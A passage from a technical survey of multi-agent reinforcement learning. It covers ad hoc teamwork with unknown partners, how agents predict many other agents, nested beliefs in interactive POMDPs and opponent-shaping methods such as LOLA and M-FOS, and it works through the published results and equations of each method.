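The experts can learn to specialise in different opponents without labels for the opponents' types. He et al. tried only two to four experts. They also tested DRON in a small soccer game against an opponent that either attacked or defended. The last column below gives each policy's mean score if the two types are equally common.

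| Policy | Against attackers | Against defenders | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only with attackers | 0.897 | 0.480 | 0.69 |
| Trained only with defenders | −0.272 | 0.504 | 0.12 |
| Trained with both, no opponent model | 0.811 | 0.498 | 0.65 |
| DRON with experts | 0.870 | 0.486 | 0.68 |

DRON recovered about two thirds of what the generalist had lost against attackers. But the policy trained only with attackers did at least as well on average, without identifying which opponent it faced. A fixed policy was therefore good enough in this game, and the generalist fell short because its training did not find that policy. Treating a defender as an attacker lost only 0.024 points, while treating an attacker as a defender lost 1.169.

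### Choosing among specialists

Ni and colleagues' remedy, theory-of-mind-based best-response selection (TBS), divides the pool into clusters, trains a specialist for each cluster and chooses among the specialists during play.

The clusters come from cross-play, a test that pairs agents trained separately. Suppose agents A₁ and A₂ trained together, as did B₁ and B₂. The similarity of the two pairs is

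s(A, B) = [U(A₁, B₂) + U(B₁, A₂)] / [U(A₁, A₂) + U(B₁, B₂)]

If each original pair earns 200 and the two mixed pairs earn 60 and 100, the similarity is 160/400 = 0.4. A clustering algorithm groups pairs with high similarity and determines the number of clusters. In a kitchen called Large Room, it sorted a pool of ten into three clusters. For each cluster, TBS trains one best response to its partners.

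To choose a specialist, TBS uses recurrent networks that predict the partner's next intention, such as picking up an onion or delivering a dish. One network per cluster learns only from partners in that cluster, and a global network learns from all of them. During play, each receives the same observations and gives every intention j a probability at every step t. TBS adds up how far each cluster's predictions are from the global network's:

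D_i = Σ_t Σ_j KL(p_i,t[j] ‖ p_global,t[j])

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. TBS starts with a random specialist, then at every step selects the one whose cluster has the smallest D. TBS compares predictions with other predictions, so an error in the global network can lead it to the wrong specialist. Bayes' rule would instead score each cluster against what the partner actually did.

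The main tests used seven Overcooked layouts, with ten training partners and ten held-out partners. Each partner received random bonuses for events such as picking up a plate, so that they would differ. TBS did at least as well as a single best response in six layouts when agents could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it. It also scored higher on average than a method that chose specialists by Bayesian updating, although that method more often took the same action as the partner's original teammate.

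Ni and colleagues then varied the pool from 5 to 75 partners and tested both methods with 25 held-out partners, using only Overcooked's Counter Circuit layout. Both methods improved as the pool grew, but the single policy improved less. K may have grown less than fifteenfold, since many of the 75 partners may have played alike.

Besides adaptation, training time or memory could have produced the difference. The paper lists 40 million steps for training a best response. If the single policy and each specialist both received that much, the single policy had about 530,000 steps with each of its 75 partners, while a specialist for one of three equal clusters had 1.6 million with each of its 25. The intention networks were recurrent, but the researchers trained the policies with DQN, which has no memory in its standard form. If the single policy had no memory, it could respond to what its partner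 was doing at the moment but not to what the partner had done earlier.

A larger pool also exposes the ego agent to more situations. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained agents only in self-play but started their episodes from situations that had arisen between agents from different runs. In Counter Circuit, ordinary self-play agents scored 163 with their own partners and 59 with others, while agents trained from the varied starting points scored 184 with their own partners and 140 with others. Much of the difficulty with new partners came from unfamiliar situations rather than clashing conventions. This may be why even a generalist kept improving as the pool grew.

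### Strategies from a latent space

TALENTS, a related method, finds its clusters in behaviour rather than in cross-play scores. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) train a network to compress stretches of play into embeddings from which it can predict a partner's next actions. They cluster the embeddings and use the same network to generate new partners from each cluster. They then train one policy that takes the cluster as an input and adjusts its preference for each action accordingly.

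During play, every cluster has a weight, which shrinks when the cluster predicts the partner's action badly. After each update, TALENTS redistributes a small share of the total weight equally among all clusters, so that no cluster's weight falls too low to recover. In tests where the partner changed halfway through an episode, a version without this redistribution stuck with its old estimate and earned less in the second half.

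The scores below compare TALENTS with a single best response and with GAMMA, a method from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024). Like TALENTS, GAMMA generates new partners from a learned model of the pool, but it does not sort them into clusters. The scores are averages over three kinds of training pool, with twelve held-out partners.

| Layout | TALENTS | GAMMA | Single best response |
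|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 461 | 418 | 387 |
| Hallway | 688 | 377 | 232 |
| Ring | 547 | 454 | 90 |
| Forced Coordination | 28 | 41 | 70 |
| Overall | 431 | 323 | 195 |

TALENTS scores 237 points more than the single best response overall, and GAMMA scores 128 more. More than half of the improvement may therefore come from using generated partners, without identifying the partner's cluster. Li and colleagues suggest that preparing for a broad range of partners, including uncooperative ones, hurts performance in Forced Coordination, where the layout rigidly divides the work and each cook must stick to a precise role. In a study with 119 people across three of the layouts, teams with TALENTS scored higher than teams with either alternative.

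### Single policies that do adapt

Other experiments show that a single policy can take account of its partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained a version of their recurrent cook that saw only its own square of the kitchen, so it could not watch its partners, which ranged from reliable to erratic. The team reports 9.43 soups per episode with new partners, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory. In games that mix cooperation and competition, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) reports that single best-response policies tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

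The ego agent trained by Teiletche and colleagues also changed roles. It served soup when its partner fetched onions, and fetched onions when its partner handled the dishes. Agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play almost never put onions in the pot, because their training pool had too little variety and nearly all the partners in it did that job for them. However, an agent that can see the whole kitchen may change roles because a pot is full, without identifying its partner's type.

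A policy can also follow its partner too readily. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trained recurrent best responses for games with several conventions, some worth more than others. In a game of matching actions, most of these policies adopted a fixed partner's convention within one to three steps. But they also adopted the partner's convention when the partner could have switched to one worth more. In a manufacturing game, two adaptable agents could also get stuck, each waiting for the other to commit.

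Sriraman and colleagues added partners to the pool that could follow some conventions but not all. The new policy, still a single network, spent three to six steps trying to move the partner to a better convention before giving in. When the conventions had different values, it earned up to 5% less with fixed partners and 10–50% more with adaptable ones.

If most partners in a pool follow one convention, a policy that maximises its average return will favour that convention. To counter this without training specialists, Sriraman and colleagues grouped the partners by cross-play and sampled each cluster equally often. This improved a single policy's return by up to 40% in a deliberately unbalanced matching game.

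The single policy can be a program instead of a neural network. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), language models such as GPT-6 Astra write programs that serve as policies for OvercookedV2 and two card games. Some of these programs include routines for adapting to a partner during play.

### When the clusters do not fit

Specialists work best when partners fall into a few distinct groups. Ni and colleagues tried two to five clusters, with a pool of ten, and found little difference in performance. The result is weak evidence about populations with dozens of types. Each specialist took one to two GPU-hours to train, so total training compute rises with the number of clusters. Sriraman and colleagues, who must set the number of conventions by hand, call environments with many overlapping conventions an open question.

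The signalling game shows why overlap matters. Two different codes agree on at most two of the four signals, so a Bob that uses the wrong code is wrong at least as often as it is right. The cross-play score is then 0 or less, and TBS treats every negative similarity as 0. So if the agents never bail out, all 24 codes look equally unrelated, and each needs its own specialist. A policy with memory can handle nearly all of them with one rule, by repeating whatever number followed the same signal last time.

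TBS always selects the nearest cluster, even if the partner belongs to none. If the partner's code is missing from the pool and the closest specialist agrees with it on two signals, that specialist scores 0 on average, no better than a Bob that always bails out. A specialist that agrees on only one signal scores −8. TBS doesn't test for poor fit, though such a test could send the ego agent back to a cautious general policy.

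Li and colleagues say that a truly new strategy only reduces performance to that of the best response to the closest known one. The mathematics supports a weaker claim. For an episode of T steps that divides into m stretches, each with its own best cluster, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gives a bound on regret of order

√(T · (m ln K + m ln(T/m)))

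where K is the number of clusters. Regret here is the extra loss compared with choosing the best cluster in every stretch. K enters only through its logarithm, so a long list need not make selection much worse. But the loss that TALENTS minimises measures how badly it predicts the partner's actions, not how much reward the team misses. The closest cluster may predict a new partner fairly well and still call for the wrong response. Generating more partners doesn't fill every gap either. In one GAMMA experiment, no partner in the original pool had learned to use tomatoes, so the generated partners didn't use them, and the resulting agent coped poorly with human players.

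Defining intentions by hand was less of a problem in Overcooked. Ni and colleagues wrote a list of 44 intentions, but a program labelled the training data by looking ahead to what each agent did next. The full list did best, though shorter lists of 11 and 6 intentions gave similar results, as did the six basic actions. This labelling is easy in Overcooked because every intention ends in a visible act, such as dropping an onion in a particular pot. The labels are only right if agents don't change their minds on the way. TALENTS needs no list of strategies, but it predicts high-level actions such as picking up a plate, so a designer still has to decide what counts as an action.

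## Predicting many agents in the same episode

In the kitchens and signalling games, the ego agent had one partner of unknown type. With several other agents, it has to predict all of them at every step, even if it knows their types. With six actions each, three opponents have 6³ = 216 joint actions, and six opponents have 6⁶ = 46,656. If the ego agent's best action depends on the whole combination, it has to weight every joint action by its probability.

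Sun, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with Speculative Opponent Models*, faced this problem in Pommerman, a grid game in which four players try to blow one another up and each sees only a 5×5 area. Their method, DOMAC, gives the ego agent one network per opponent. Network k takes in the ego agent's own observation o and outputs a probability μ_k for each action of opponent k. A policy network π gives the ego agent's action probabilities for any joint action b of the p opponents, and DOMAC averages over b:

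ρ(a | o) = Σ_b π(a | b, o) · μ₁(b₁ | o) · … · μ_p(b_p | o)

With three opponents, the sum has 216 terms, so DOMAC uses a random sample of them. In tests with 60, 80, 120 and 180 samples, performance improved gradually with sample size, but 80 samples did about as well as 120 or 180. The reported running time rose from 9.3 seconds with 80 samples to 42.1 with 180, so DOMAC uses 80.

This test varied neither N nor K, so it doesn't show how many samples a larger group would need. The number of samples need not grow in proportion to the number of joint actions. If the ego agent estimates a probability by averaging over 80 random samples, the standard error is at most 0.5/√80 ≈ 0.06, whatever the number of opponents. In a StarCraft II battle against six opponents, DOMAC used 323 samples, which would be under 1% of the joint actions even if each opponent had only six actions. Sampling is less reliable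 for rare events. A combination with a probability of 1% is missing from 80 samples about 45% of the time, which matters if that combination traps the ego agent.

DOMAC's opponent models are "speculative" because they never receive the opponents' true actions or observations, even in training. They learn only from the rewards of the ego agent's team. Two checks in a game with two prey suggest that the networks still learn about opponents' actions, rather than some unrelated signal that happens to be useful. Performance fell when the prey were hidden from the hunters' observations, and when the networks' output size was changed so that it no longer matched the prey's five actions.

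They also compared DOMAC with a version that used the opponents' true policies. The percentages below are the share of the training budget each version needed to match the best score of MAAC, which has no opponent models.

| Game | Opponents | Speculative models | True policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, three hunters | 1 | 31.1% | 29.9% |
| Predator-prey, five hunters | 2 | 30.2% | 16.9% |
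| Pommerman, all against all | 3 | 39.1% | 35.8% |
| StarCraft, five mixed units a side | 5 | 31.6% | 28.4% |
| StarCraft, five marines against six | 6 | 29.3% | 27.6% |
| StarCraft, nine mixed units a side | 9 | 70.1% | 46.7% |

The gap is widest with nine opponents, but it is also wide with two and narrow with six. The games differ in their rules, maps and opponents' behaviour as well as in N, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of N.

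### Separate, shared and joint models

DOMAC's separate networks are one of three basic designs. The ego agent can also run one shared network once for each other agent, or use a joint network that assigns a probability to each joint action. Suppose there are nine other agents with six actions each, and the last layer of each network receives 128 numbers.

| | One model per agent | One shared model | One joint model |
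|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the last layer | 6,912 | 768 | About 1.3 billion |
| Training examples after 1,000 steps | 1,000 per model | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| What it misses | What the agents have in common; correlated choices | Individual habits, unless its input reveals the type; correlated choices | Nothing in principle, but most joint actions never occur in the data |

The shared model is the natural choice if all nine agents are of one type, since every agent's behaviour is then evidence about all the others. With many types, it needs an embedding of each agent as an input, or it will predict the average behaviour for every agent. Separate models avoid this problem, but each has to learn the same basic facts separately, such as that robots can't move through walls, and a new agent has no model. Another option is a single embedding for the whole group, which MIX used in football.

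A joint model can avoid the enormous last layer by predicting the agents' actions one at a time, each conditional on those already predicted. This keeps the correlations between agents and needs only six outputs at each step. But the ego agent still has to average over the joint actions, or sample them, before choosing its own action.

### How errors combine

Suppose the ego agent predicts each agent correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. With m other agents, it gets every prediction right with probability 0.95^m, which is 81% for four agents, 36% for 20 and 0.6% for 99. To get all 99 right 95% of the time, it would need to predict each one correctly 99.95% of the time. Looking further ahead has a similar effect, because predicting four agents for five steps takes 20 predictions.

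Many tasks don't require every prediction to be right. Suppose each robot leaves a warehouse by the north or south exit, and the ego agent wants to avoid the busier one. The ego agent only needs to know how many robots are heading for each exit. If its errors are equally likely in either direction, some of them cancel, and the standard deviation of the error in each exit's count is √(0.05m).

| Other agents | All predictions right | Typical error in the total | As a share of the group |
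|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 0.4 robots | 11% |
| 20 | 36% | 1.0 robots | 5% |
| 99 | 0.6% | 2.2 robots | 2% |

As N grows, prediction becomes almost impossible by the first measure but easier by the last. Mean-field methods, which replace many agents with their average behaviour, depend on prediction becoming easier in this last sense.

Prediction errors cancel in the total only if they are at least partly independent, and a shared model's errors may not be. If all 99 robots have the same type and the model has a 5% chance of misjudging that type, it may be wrong about all of them at once. All 99 predictions are then right 95% of the time, but the typical error in the total is 22 robots. If K is instead nine, with 11 robots of each type, and the model misjudges each type independently with the same 5% probability, the chance that every prediction is right falls to 63%, but the typical error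 in the total also falls, to about seven robots.

Often an agent needs to predict only the agents nearest to it. A foraging robot may need to predict only the four robots around its item, in which case it gets all the relevant predictions right 81% of the time, whether the group has five robots or a hundred. Predicting only nearby agents works less well over longer periods, because robots that are now far away may arrive. It also fails in tasks where a single agent can decide the outcome. In FortAttack, a game in which one team defends a fort from another, the defenders lose if even one attacker reaches the fort, so a good estimate of how many attackers are going left is little use if the defenders miss the one going right.

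### Graph-based policy learning

*Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* introduced GPL, a method for open ad hoc teamwork, in which teammates enter and leave during an episode and each keeps its type until it leaves. An ordinary network takes an input of fixed length, so designers have to reserve space for absent agents. GPL instead uses graph neural networks, which represent each agent as a node and apply the same computation to every node and every connection, however many there are.

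GPL first gives each agent a type embedding. At every step, a recurrent network updates the embedding using the agent's features, such as its position and level, and information about the rest of the environment. When an agent leaves, GPL deletes its embedding, and a new agent starts with a vector of zeros. The network learns, without type labels, to produce embeddings that help the later stages predict actions and rewards.

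Next, a graph network uses the embeddings to predict each teammate's action. It passes information between the nodes, so its prediction for one agent can take account of the others. GPL then treats the teammates' choices as independent given the state and the embeddings, and multiplies their probabilities.

The third stage estimates the value of a joint action, which is the return the ego agent can expect after it. GPL splits this value into a part for each agent and a part for each pair:

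Q(s, a) = Σ_j Q_j(a_j | s) + Σ_(j,k) Q_jk(a_j, a_k | s)

One network estimates all the individual parts and another all the pairwise parts, using the embeddings to tell agents apart. To find the value of its own action a_i, the ego agent averages over what the others may do. If q(a_j) is the predicted probability that agent j takes action a_j, the result is

Q̄(s, a_i) = Q_i(a_i) + Σ_j Σ_(a_j) q(a_j) · [Q_j(a_j) + Q_ij(a_i, a_j)] + C

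where C collects the parts for pairs of other agents. With nine teammates and six actions, this takes about 1,400 terms for each of the ego agent's actions, instead of one for each of the teammates' ten million joint actions. The number of terms grows with the square of the team size.

C is the same for every action the ego agent might take, so it affects the estimated value but not the choice of action. The ego agent needs only each teammate's own action probabilities to choose, so it doesn't matter for the choice whether teammates' actions are correlated. A bad prediction about one teammate distorts only that teammate's terms, so GPL doesn't depend on getting every prediction right at once.

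These advantages come from the assumption that value depends only on individuals and pairs. Three level-1 robots beside a level-3 item, for example, collect it only if all three try, and no sum of individual and pairwise terms can represent that exactly. If all eight combinations of trying and not trying are equally common, the best pairwise fit is off by an eighth of the reward for every combination. Correlation between the teammates' actions matters here too, because it changes how often both try at once. The researchers acknowledge that the pairwise form can lower returns under some reward functions.

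### Training with three, testing with five

The researchers trained GPL with up to three agents on a team and tested it with up to five, in level-based foraging, Wolfpack and FortAttack. In Wolfpack, at least two hunters must stand next to a prey to catch it, larger packs get a larger reward, and a hunter that approaches a prey alone is penalized. In FortAttack, these limits on team size applied to both teams.

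Foraging and Wolfpack each had nine teammate types, drawn at random whenever an agent entered. To check that the types required different responses, the researchers trained ordinary learners with single teammates. No learner did best with every type, not even the one trained with all nine. The team-size test varied N and kept K fixed, but the number of possible line-ups grew with N. Ignoring order, nine types make 45 line-ups for two teammates and 495 for four.

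The table shows returns in the larger teams, averaged over eight training runs. All the methods except GPL estimate the value of the ego agent's action directly.

| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL | 2.32 | 36.4 | 14.2 |
| Graph network, predictions as extra inputs | 1.80 | 30.9 | 8.1 |
| Graph network, no predictions | 2.07 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary network, predictions as extra inputs | 1.22 | 14.2 | −3.5 |
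| Ordinary network, no predictions | 1.41 | 20.6 | −3.5 |

Predictions helped most when GPL used them as weights in the formula above. When a network received them as extra inputs, they lowered the average return in foraging for either kind of network, and in Wolfpack for the ordinary one. GPL's formula is the same for any number of agents, but a network that receives predictions as inputs has to learn how to combine them, and what it learns with three agents may not work with five.

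In foraging, the methods in the table earned similar returns during training, so the differences between them mostly reflect how well they coped with larger teams. GPL's lead over the graph network without predictions is within the margin of error in that game. The FortAttack comparison may favour GPL, because the researchers tried many training settings for the ordinary network without success, then chose settings that worked for GPL and reused them for the other methods. In the other two games they tuned the settings for the ordinary network, so any bias there works against GPL. The table doesn't measure how much GPL loses by training on small teams, which would require a comparison with an agent trained in teams of five.

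Extra agents also helped GPL learn. In FortAttack, an untrained defender rarely hits anyone, so it gets little experience of successful shooting. But GPL uses the same networks for all defenders, so once it learned that a teammate's shot at a nearby attacker was valuable, it also gave a higher value to the ego agent's shots. During training, the value it gave such shots had a correlation of 0.85 with the ego agent's return.

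### New team sizes and new types

*A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* extended GPL to settings where the ego agent sees only part of the environment, and tested changes in team size and teammate types separately. The first test again raised the maximum team size from three agents to five and kept the same types. PPO, a standard single-agent algorithm with no agent model, earned returns comparable to those of the GPL versions. The second test introduced teammate types absent from training. In foraging, PPO's average return was 0.03, while the three best GPL versions averaged between 0.76 and 0.80. The gap was smaller in Wolfpack, where PPO averaged 18.4 and the three best GPL versions averaged between 21.3 and 23.8. In these games, unfamiliar types were harder than larger teams for an agent without a model of its teammates.

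One version of GPL kept a joint belief about the whole team using a particle filter, which maintains a set of complete guesses ("particles") about which teammates are present, where they are, what types they are and what they just did. With unfamiliar types in Wolfpack, its average return rose from 12.9 with one particle to 18.1 with ten, still below that of the versions that compressed their past observations into embeddings. The researchers suggest that it needed more particles and more training, since each particle has to describe every teammate.

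The particle filter was best at inferring whether unseen teammates were present, but this didn't raise its returns. Across the methods, accuracy in predicting teammates' actions was the best guide to performance, and knowing who was present mattered least. An ego agent may therefore not need to model everything about a large group accurately, but the evidence covers only small teams. The researchers expected GPL's pairwise values to work well in small teams and did not study much larger ones.

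### Treating a team as a coalition

*Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical basis for GPL's pairwise formula, which began as a practical device. It treats the team as a coalition that agents may prefer to stay in or leave. Each pair of agents has an affinity, and an agent's preference for a team is the sum of its affinities with the other members. A team is stable if no group of agents could form its own team in which none of them is worse off and at least one is better off. If affinities are symmetric, a team that maximises the sum of everyone's preferences is stable.

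Wang and colleagues take the ego agent's reward to be this sum. The joint value then splits into individual and pairwise parts, as in GPL, but the pairwise values must also be symmetric and never negative. Their algorithm, CIAO, builds these requirements into GPL. It has a complete version, which keeps every pair, and a star version, which keeps only the pairs that include the ego agent.

They trained both versions in foraging and Wolfpack with up to three agents and tested them with up to five and up to nine, varying the number of agents. Over five training runs, the complete version outperformed GPL in most comparisons. Versions whose pairwise values were forced to be negative did markedly worse. These results support CIAO's constraints more than its explanation of why teams stay together, because teammates in these games leave after a set number of steps, whatever their preferences.

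The star version tended to do better with fewer agents and the complete version with more. The researchers suggest that in a larger team the ego agent must influence some teammates through others. Another possible explanation is that the values for pairs of teammates help during training, by accounting for rewards that teammates produce together and that the star version would have to attribute to someone else. These values don't affect the immediate choice of action, because CIAO chooses actions in the same way as GPL.

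CIAO also relies on GPL's graph networks to generalise across types. The game theory determines the form of the value function, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will give an unfamiliar teammate a useful embedding. The researchers tested this with teams of up to five, with at most one type carried over from training, so both N and the set of types changed, though K need not have grown. CIAO did better than GPL overall, and the star version generalised better than the complete one, although the complete version had suited larger teams better. The theory also assumes that teammates don't adapt to one another.

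### When a designer controls several agents

In N-agent ad hoc teamwork, a designer controls several agents instead of one, and they must work with several unknown agents. Controlling more of the team leaves fewer unknown agents to predict. If a designer controls five of ten robots, each with six actions, the other five have 7,776 joint actions, compared with about ten million for the nine unknown robots that a single ego agent would face. If each unknown robot can be one of ten types, the number of possible combinations of types falls from a billion to 100,000. But the controlled robots still have to coordinate. Unless they can communicate, each must also predict what the other controlled robots will do, and those robots may have observed different things and reached different conclusions about the unknown ones.

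The StarCraft battles used to test DOMAC also have several controlled and several uncontrolled agents, but the opponents are the same in training and testing.

A system that can accept any number of agents may still fail with unfamiliar numbers. Wang, Shelim and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier theory-of-mind methods can't generalise to new group sizes because they need to know the number and roles of the agents in advance. In their method, *MetaMind*, each agent learns to infer its own goals and beliefs from its past actions, then applies the same inference to others. The method combines the results into a "collective belief" that doesn't depend on the order of the agents, and uses this to plan.

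Their main test of generalisation, however, changed a teammate and kept the team size, N, fixed. On each of eight StarCraft maps, they replaced one member of a trained team with an agent from a different training run and allowed a small amount of further learning. MetaMind's median win rate, averaged over the maps, was 62.7%, compared with 25.9% for MARIE, a method that shares information between agents during training. This is good evidence that MetaMind can cope with one unfamiliar teammate, but the replacement came from the same kind of training as the agent it replaced.

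In another experiment, a single MetaMind model learned 13 maps with different numbers of units. The model had trained on all of these maps, so none tested it on a new group size. It needed 12.3 steps of behaviour on average to identify other agents' goals, compared with 5.3 for models trained on one map each. The maps also differ in terrain and unit types, so the experiment can't show whether these or the numbers of units slowed the model down.

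## Agents that learn and agents that model each other

Most of the methods described so far rely on the other agents keeping the same policies, but those policies often change. The ego agent and a teammate may each be trying to work out the other's type, so each one's behaviour depends on what it believes about the other. The teammate may also be learning, in which case its future policy depends partly on the ego agent's current behaviour.

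### What a nested belief contains

In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2005), Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi proposed the interactive POMDP, a formal model of agents that reason about each other. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes a single agent that can't see the state of the world. The agent gives each possible state a probability, updates these probabilities after every observation, and uses them to plan. In the interactive version, the agent also gives probabilities to possible models of the other agents.

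A model can be as simple as a table of how often the other agent takes each action. An "intentional" model treats the other agent as rational. It consists of that agent's belief and a "frame", which covers the agent's possible actions, sensors, rewards and understanding of how the world works. The other agent's belief may itself include models of the ego agent, so the nesting could continue forever, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit it to a chosen level.

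The running example is a game with two agents and two doors. One door hides a tiger and the other a prize. At each step an agent can listen, for a reward of −1, or open a door, for a reward of 10 if it finds the prize and −100 if it finds the tiger. An agent that listens hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. It may also hear a creak, which suggests that the other agent has opened a door. When the other agent opens a door, the tiger's position is redrawn at random, so what the ego agent had learned about it is no longer useful.

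| Level | What the belief covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The state of the world | The tiger is on the left with probability 0.7 |
| 1 | The state and the other agent's level-0 belief | The tiger could be on either side, but the other agent probably knows which |
| 2 | The state and the other agent's level-1 belief | The other agent probably thinks that the ego agent knows where the tiger is |

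To update a nested belief, the ego agent has to consider what the other agent may have observed. Suppose neither agent knows at first which door the tiger is behind, both listen, and the ego agent hears a growl from the left and no creak. Its probability that the tiger is behind the left door rises to 0.85. The other agent has also heard a growl, so its own probability for the left door is now either 0.85 or 0.15. The ego agent assigns a probability of 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 to the other agent's figure being 0.85, so it is less certain of the other agent's belief than of the tiger's location.

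A level-0 belief in this game is a single number. A level-1 belief consists of a curve for each position of the tiger, showing how likely the other agent is to hold each possible level-0 belief. A level-2 belief is a probability distribution over such curves. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, prove that no computable belief at level 2 or above can assign a probability to every lower-level belief. They use random samples of models instead.

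### Counting nested models

With two agents and at most M candidate models at each level, an agent that reasons to level l has to solve on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs, as Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note. Extra agents have the same effect as extra candidates. If there are m other agents, the ego agent considers mM models at the top level. Each of these contains a belief about m agents and so needs mM models of its own. The total is

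mM + (mM)² + … + (mM)^l

| Other agents (m) | Candidates for each (M) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 155 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 110 | 1,110 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 420 | 8,420 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 1,640 | 65,640 |

Each candidate consists of a frame and a belief, so modelling a population of K types usually requires at least K candidates. At level 3, doubling either the number of other agents or the number of candidates multiplies the computation by about eight.

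Belief updates take much longer at greater depth. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz timed a single update in the two-agent tiger game on a computer of the period. With 500 samples, it took 0.15 seconds at level 1 and 2 minutes 23 seconds at level 2. With 1,000 samples, it took 0.33 seconds at level 1 and 11 minutes 41 seconds at level 2. Doubling the samples therefore roughly doubled the time at level 1 but multiplied it by almost five at level 2.

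The belief is easier to store if the ego agent keeps a separate belief about each of the other agents, as it can with types. Sonu, Chen and Doshi (2015) do this in *Individual Planning in Agent Populations*. Their method handled over a thousand agents, mainly by ignoring which individual takes each action. They knew of no earlier interactive POMDP method that had handled more than five.

The exponential growth with depth comes from private information, because each imagined agent has its own belief, which requires its own set of models one level down. If every agent can see the full state, this branching disappears. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (Hoang and Low, 2013) starts from an opponent that acts at random and computes the best response to it, then the best response to that, and so on. The cost then grows only in proportion to the depth.

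### Predicting how an opponent learns

A learning agent poses a different problem, because a model fitted to its past behaviour describes a policy it no longer follows. One remedy is to model the learning itself. Davies, Tian and Wang (2020), in *Learning to Model Opponent Learning*, trained a recurrent network to summarise each episode and use the summaries to track how an opponent's policy changed. A second recurrent network followed events within the current episode, and the model combined the two to predict the opponent's next action. They tested this in Keep-Away, a game in which a defender tries to keep an attacker from a goal. The model predicted the attacker's actions more accurately than a version that did not track the attacker's learning, and the defender played better when using it.

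The training data take a lot of computation to produce, however, because each example of how an opponent learns is a complete run in which both agents train until their policies settle. Keep-Away also has only one opponent. With several learners, each one's progress depends on the others', so a run with one set of opponents may be little help in predicting a run with another.

### Opponent shaping and the LOLA update

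If the ego agent can predict how another agent will learn, it can also choose actions to try to influence that learning, which is called opponent shaping. Foerster and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018 with a method called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA).

Let θ₁ stand for the parameters of the ego agent's policy and θ₂ for those of the other agent's, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected returns. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in the direction that increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. LOLA instead tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the step that the other agent is about to take, as Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. If the other agent follows its own gradient with step size η, then Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂. To a first approximation, the LOLA update is

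θ₁ ← θ₁ + α · [ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂) · ∂V₁/∂θ₂ ]

where α is the ego agent's own step size. The first term in the brackets is the ordinary gradient. The second is the shaping term, which differentiates through the other agent's learning step. Its mixed second derivative measures how a change in the ego agent's policy alters the direction in which the other agent learns. The factor ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the ego agent gains from such a change in the other's policy.

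Suppose the other agent does the ego agent a favour with probability θ₂ in each round, and the ego agent returns it with probability θ₁. Each favour lowers the giver's reward by 1 and raises the receiver's by 2, so the expected reward per round is V₁ = 2θ₂ − θ₁θ₂ for the ego agent and V₂ = 2θ₁θ₂ − θ₂ for the other agent. At θ₁ = 0.2 and θ₂ = 0.5, the ego agent's ordinary gradient is −0.5, so an ordinary learner returns fewer favours. The other agent's gradient is 2θ₁ − 1 = −0.6, so it also learns to do fewer favours. With η = 0.25, LOLA's shaping term adds 0.25 × 2 × 1.8 = 0.9 to the ego agent's gradient. The total is +0.4, so a LOLA agent returns more favours. Once θ₁ rises above 0.5, doing favours increases the other agent's expected reward, and it learns to do more of them.

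To compute the shaping term, LOLA needs the other agent's rewards, learning rule, step size and policy parameters, or a model in place of those parameters. LOLA also assumes that the other agent is a "naive learner", which follows its own gradient and ignores other agents' learning. This puts LOLA one level above its opponent in a nested model. When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes the other is naive. A later variant called COLA instead assumes that both agents are shaping.

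### Shaping without a model of the learner

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, does not use an explicit model of the opponent. It treats the opponent's entire learning process as one long game and learns to play it by trial and error. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS rediscovered a strategy for extorting cooperation that Press and Dyson had published in 2012.

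Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) describe such training in *Leading the Pack*. A trial consists of many episodes. After each episode, the opponent takes a learning step, while the shaping agent only adds the episode to its memory. The shaping agent updates its policy parameters at the end of the trial, based on the reward it collected across all the episodes. The next trial starts with a fresh opponent.

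This takes many complete learning runs because each trial produces only one total. An early sacrifice brings a benefit only after the opponent has learned from it, and a good total may just be luck. Souly and colleagues used SHAPER, a simplified descendant of M-FOS, with trials of 1,000 episodes and 100 rounds per episode. SHAPER compared 100 candidate policies before each update, so one update took at least 100 trials, or ten million rounds.

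*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies this approach to language models. The shaping model likewise updates only after a full trial, but it still faces a single opponent.

### One prey against three learning predators

In *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested whether shaping and related methods still help against several learners. They used three kinds of opponent: agents with fixed policies, naive learners that kept training with PPO, and "reasoning learners" that also predicted the ego agent's actions and took those predictions into account.

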